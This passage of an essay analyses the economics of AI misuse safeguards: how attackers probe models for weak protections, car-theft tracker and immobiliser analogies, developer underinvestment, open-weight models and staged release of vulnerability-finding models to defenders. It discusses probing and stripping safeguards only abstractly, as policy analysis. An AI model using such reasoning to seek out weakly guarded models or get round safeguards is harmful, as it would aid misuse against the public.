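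This protection disappears if attackers can test models with little effort. Suppose a probe, such as a few borderline requests, takes 0.2 units of effort and reveals how strong a safeguard is. An attacker who keeps probing finds a weak model after 2.5 probes on average, for an average gain of 3 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 2.5. Even without a separate test, an attacker can abandon any model whose safeguard hasn't failed after 2 units of effort. Each try then has a 40% chance of gaining 3 and a 60% chance of losing 2, so the attacker breaks even on average.

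| What attackers can do | Expected gain if 60% of models are strong | Share of strong models needed to deter them |
|---|---|---|
| See each model's strength | 3 | 100% |
| Probe for 0.2 | 2.5 | More than 93% |
| Probe for 1 | 0.5 | More than 67% |
| Abandon a model after spending 2 | 0 | More than 60% |
| Only pick at random and see it through | −0.6 | More than 50% |

An attacker can also probe models and post a list of the weak ones, which puts other attackers in the situation described in the top row.

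### Hidden car trackers

The best evidence that hidden protection can help other people comes from car theft. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) studies Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside which cars have one.

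According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data cover 57 US cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and include local economic conditions, policing and the age of the population. The company needed the cooperation of local police, so it entered one market at a time, which allowed a comparison between cities that had the service and cities that didn't yet have it.

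Ayres and Levitt found that every three trackers installed in central cities prevented about one car theft a year (NBER, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, 1997). Tracker owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the benefit, and the rest went to other people in the area. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more tracker benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost. Thefts fell by half in Boston after the trackers arrived, but crime was changing rapidly in those years, so this one city's drop is weaker evidence than the comparison across cities.

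Only about 2% of an area's cars had a tracker after five years, but the slides suggest why so few could matter. If 3% of cars have trackers, a "chop shop" that takes apart 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker, which would lead the police to the shop. With 100 cars a year, the chance is 95%.

A visible lock, by contrast, can lead a thief to steal a different car. In Mexico, thieves could learn which models had the same tracker, because Ford installed Lojack in certain models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that the risk of theft for protected cars fell by 48%. This prevented about 119 thefts a year, but thefts of the same models in states without the service rose by about 22, which offset 18% of the reduction. He found no clear increase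 in thefts of other models.

His earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that thieves replaced most of the prevented thefts with others in neighbouring states. The later estimate suggests that displacement occurs but is far from complete. It may be greater for AI, since an attacker can open another company's chatbot much more easily than a thief can move to another state.

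Filters resemble the advertised trackers because users can test them, while quiet monitoring that ends in a police report is more like the hidden ones. Suppose each strong developer secretly traces people who probe its model, and an attacker loses 2 on average as a result. If 60% of models are strong, the attacker loses an average of 1.2 per probe. Finding a weak model takes 2.5 probes on average, so the expected loss is 2.5 × 1.2 = 3, which cancels the gain. The comparison with car theft is limited because a chop shop needs a steady supply of cars and will eventually take in one with a tracker, whereas some attackers need to succeed only once.

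### Why developers spend too little

If most of the benefit of a safeguard goes to other companies and the public, a developer has too little reason to pay for it. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal called this kind of problem interdependent security. In one of their examples, an airline that screens its own bags can still load a dangerous bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so screening is less worthwhile when other airlines skip it.

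Suppose ten developers share misuse harm of 40 a year equally, so each bears 4. A strong safeguard costs its developer 5 a year. Attackers can't tell the models apart or probe them, so six strong safeguards are enough to deter them all. Five developers already have one. Attackers break even at that level, and we assume they still attack. A sixth developer would pay 5 to avoid a loss of 4, so it doesn't add a safeguard, even though doing so would save the ten developers 40 in total. The other five then have no reason to keep paying either. Six safeguards would cost 30 in total, less than the 40 in harm they would prevent.

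When safeguards are visible, attackers concentrate on the weak models, which changes developers' incentives. Once three developers have strong safeguards, the other seven each bear about 5.7 in harm, so spending 5 on strong safeguards is worthwhile. Each developer that does so leaves more attackers for the rest, until all ten are strong and the attackers give up. But the process starts only once three developers are strong, and it stops at any developer that bears little of the harm its model causes, which can leave every attacker using that developer's model.

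### Common minimum standards

A minimum standard could require all ten developers to have strong safeguards without waiting for one to go first. But it would have to be high enough to deter attackers. If it only raised the cost that each weak safeguard imposes on attackers from 2 to 4, their gain would fall from 3 to 1, and attackers with these payoffs would all still try. In practice, some would value misuse less and give up.

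Car theft again provides a precedent. From October 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an engine immobiliser, which stops thieves from starting a car without its key. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, compared Dutch theft rates for cars built before and after the change. They estimated that the device halved car theft on average between 1995 and 2008, even after counting thefts displaced to older cars. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), lowers the estimate to 40%. It puts the cost of preventing one theft at €1,700, the price of 34 devices at €50 each.

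The rule greatly increased the share of cars with immobilisers. Twenty years after the devices came on the market, almost 90% of Dutch cars had one, compared with about a third in the United States. But a substantial amount of theft shifted to older cars for the first ten years, and after about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the key. A standard for AI safeguards would probably need updating much sooner, because attackers can share a new jailbreak within hours.

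Developers can't recall AI models that people have already downloaded, whereas old cars eventually go to the scrapyard. Attackers can also avoid a national standard by using a model from a country without one.

### Open-weight models as the outside option

In these games, an open-weight model works like a weakly safeguarded model that everyone can find, because attackers can often remove its safeguards. The more capable it is, the more it undermines other developers' safeguards. Suppose every closed model is strongly safeguarded, and the best open model is so far behind that misuse with it is worth only 3. Attackers use the open model and gain 1 instead of 3, but their gain returns to 3 once an open model matches the closed models' capability.

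In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, an AI policy researcher, writes that openly available equivalents of private models arrive "months or years" later. She also observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

If the open model arrives months later, a safeguard delays attackers until then, and the value of the delay depends largely on how defenders use it. Suppose that once attackers have a certain capability, there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe each month until society completes a defence that ends the danger. The defence takes six months to build, and work starts when the closed model appears.

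| Delay before attackers get the capability | Chance of catastrophe if society builds the defence | Chance within ten years if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 91% |
| Three months | 5.9% | 91% |
| Six months | 0% | 90% |

A six-month delay removes the whole risk if defenders use the time, and almost none of it if they don't.

A developer might reconsider a safeguard once attackers can get the same help from an open model, because refusing to give it then mainly burdens honest users. But some attackers lack the skill or hardware to run a large model themselves, so the safeguard may still prevent some misuse. The developer would also need to keep the safeguard for anything its newer models can do that open models can't.

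### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders more time by releasing a new model to them before anyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* calculates how long this head start should be for models that can find and exploit software flaws. In the paper's game, an AI laboratory moves first and commits to a window during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. If the window is zero, both sides get the new model at the same time, and under an embargo neither side gets it.

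The defender and the attacker then race over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. Each round, both choose an action at the same time, knowing how far each side has got. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take another nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then do damage every week to users without the patch. It can instead wait for the patch and work backwards from it to an exploit. Each step except shipping has a chance of success that depends on which AI model that side uses.

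The race is zero-sum, so the researchers can solve it by working backward from the last round. They then choose the window that maximizes the laboratory's payoff, which is the defender's payoff minus a penalty for each week of delay.

The paper's success rates make it possible to calculate how long each side would take on average with a single flaw, ignoring the route through the patch:

| Models in use | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
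|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Attacker has Opus 4.6, defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both but widens the attacker's lead. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead.

The full game has the same pattern. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's payoff hardly changes, from −13.79 to −13.22, where one unit is the damage from a week of attacks on unpatched users. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender's payoff improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. A head start therefore affects the defender's payoff much more than the shared level of capability does.

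With two flaws, the best window for the Mythos Preview release is 24 weeks, which improves the defender's payoff by 3.48 over releasing the model to everyone at once. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla reportedly used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

The researchers attribute the attacker's lead to the defender's longer list of steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because under their estimates for GPT-4o the defender ships a patch after about 35 weeks, before the attacker's exploit is ready at 39 weeks. The attacker's lead with later models also reflects an estimate that AI has improved faster at writing exploits than at writing and testing patches.

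These estimates came from one language model, GPT-5.1, rather than measured data. The researchers had it play five security experts, who read benchmark results and estimated each rate. Some head start was best in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the rates, but the variation came only from disagreement among the simulated experts, so it doesn't allow for a mistake they all made. The researchers also didn't measure the loss from delay. They deliberately chose a value that put the best window between zero and the maximum, and they caution that the model doesn't give a precise duration.

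The model also assumes that the defender gets access immediately and the attacker never gets it early. A real programme reaches only selected organisations, and an attacker could steal one of their accounts. The researchers leave competition between laboratories to future work, but this matters because if attackers could download an equally capable model after 12 weeks, the last 12 weeks of a 24-week window would keep honest users waiting without holding attackers back.

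### Restriction or resilience

Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", and argues that society should focus on using it to become more resilient. Her examples include helping infrastructure operators improve their cybersecurity, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She supports modest delays to the release of open models, and better forecasts so that work on defences can start earlier. In the catastrophe example, starting the defence three months earlier would reduce the risk as much as delaying attackers by three months.

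She accepts that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. The case for long-term restriction starts from these premises. She describes a paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang conclude that society must keep such capabilities from spreading by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

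Toner replies that this gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing any fixed capability keeps falling. She compares it to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. Restrictions would become more intrusive and less effective. She finds that many people who argue for restriction, when pressed, would settle for a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

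The remaining disagreement depends largely on how long defences take to build. If the defence in the example took five years instead of six months, a six-month delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 70% to 66%. Restriction would have to last for years to make much difference, and Toner expects it to work worst over periods that long. She also admits that resilience might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years.

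Defenders with early access to a model can repair many software flaws in weeks or months. A universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, would probably take far longer, and early access would speed it up less. Developers therefore have more reason to keep strict safeguards against biological misuse for as long as attackers lack a good substitute.
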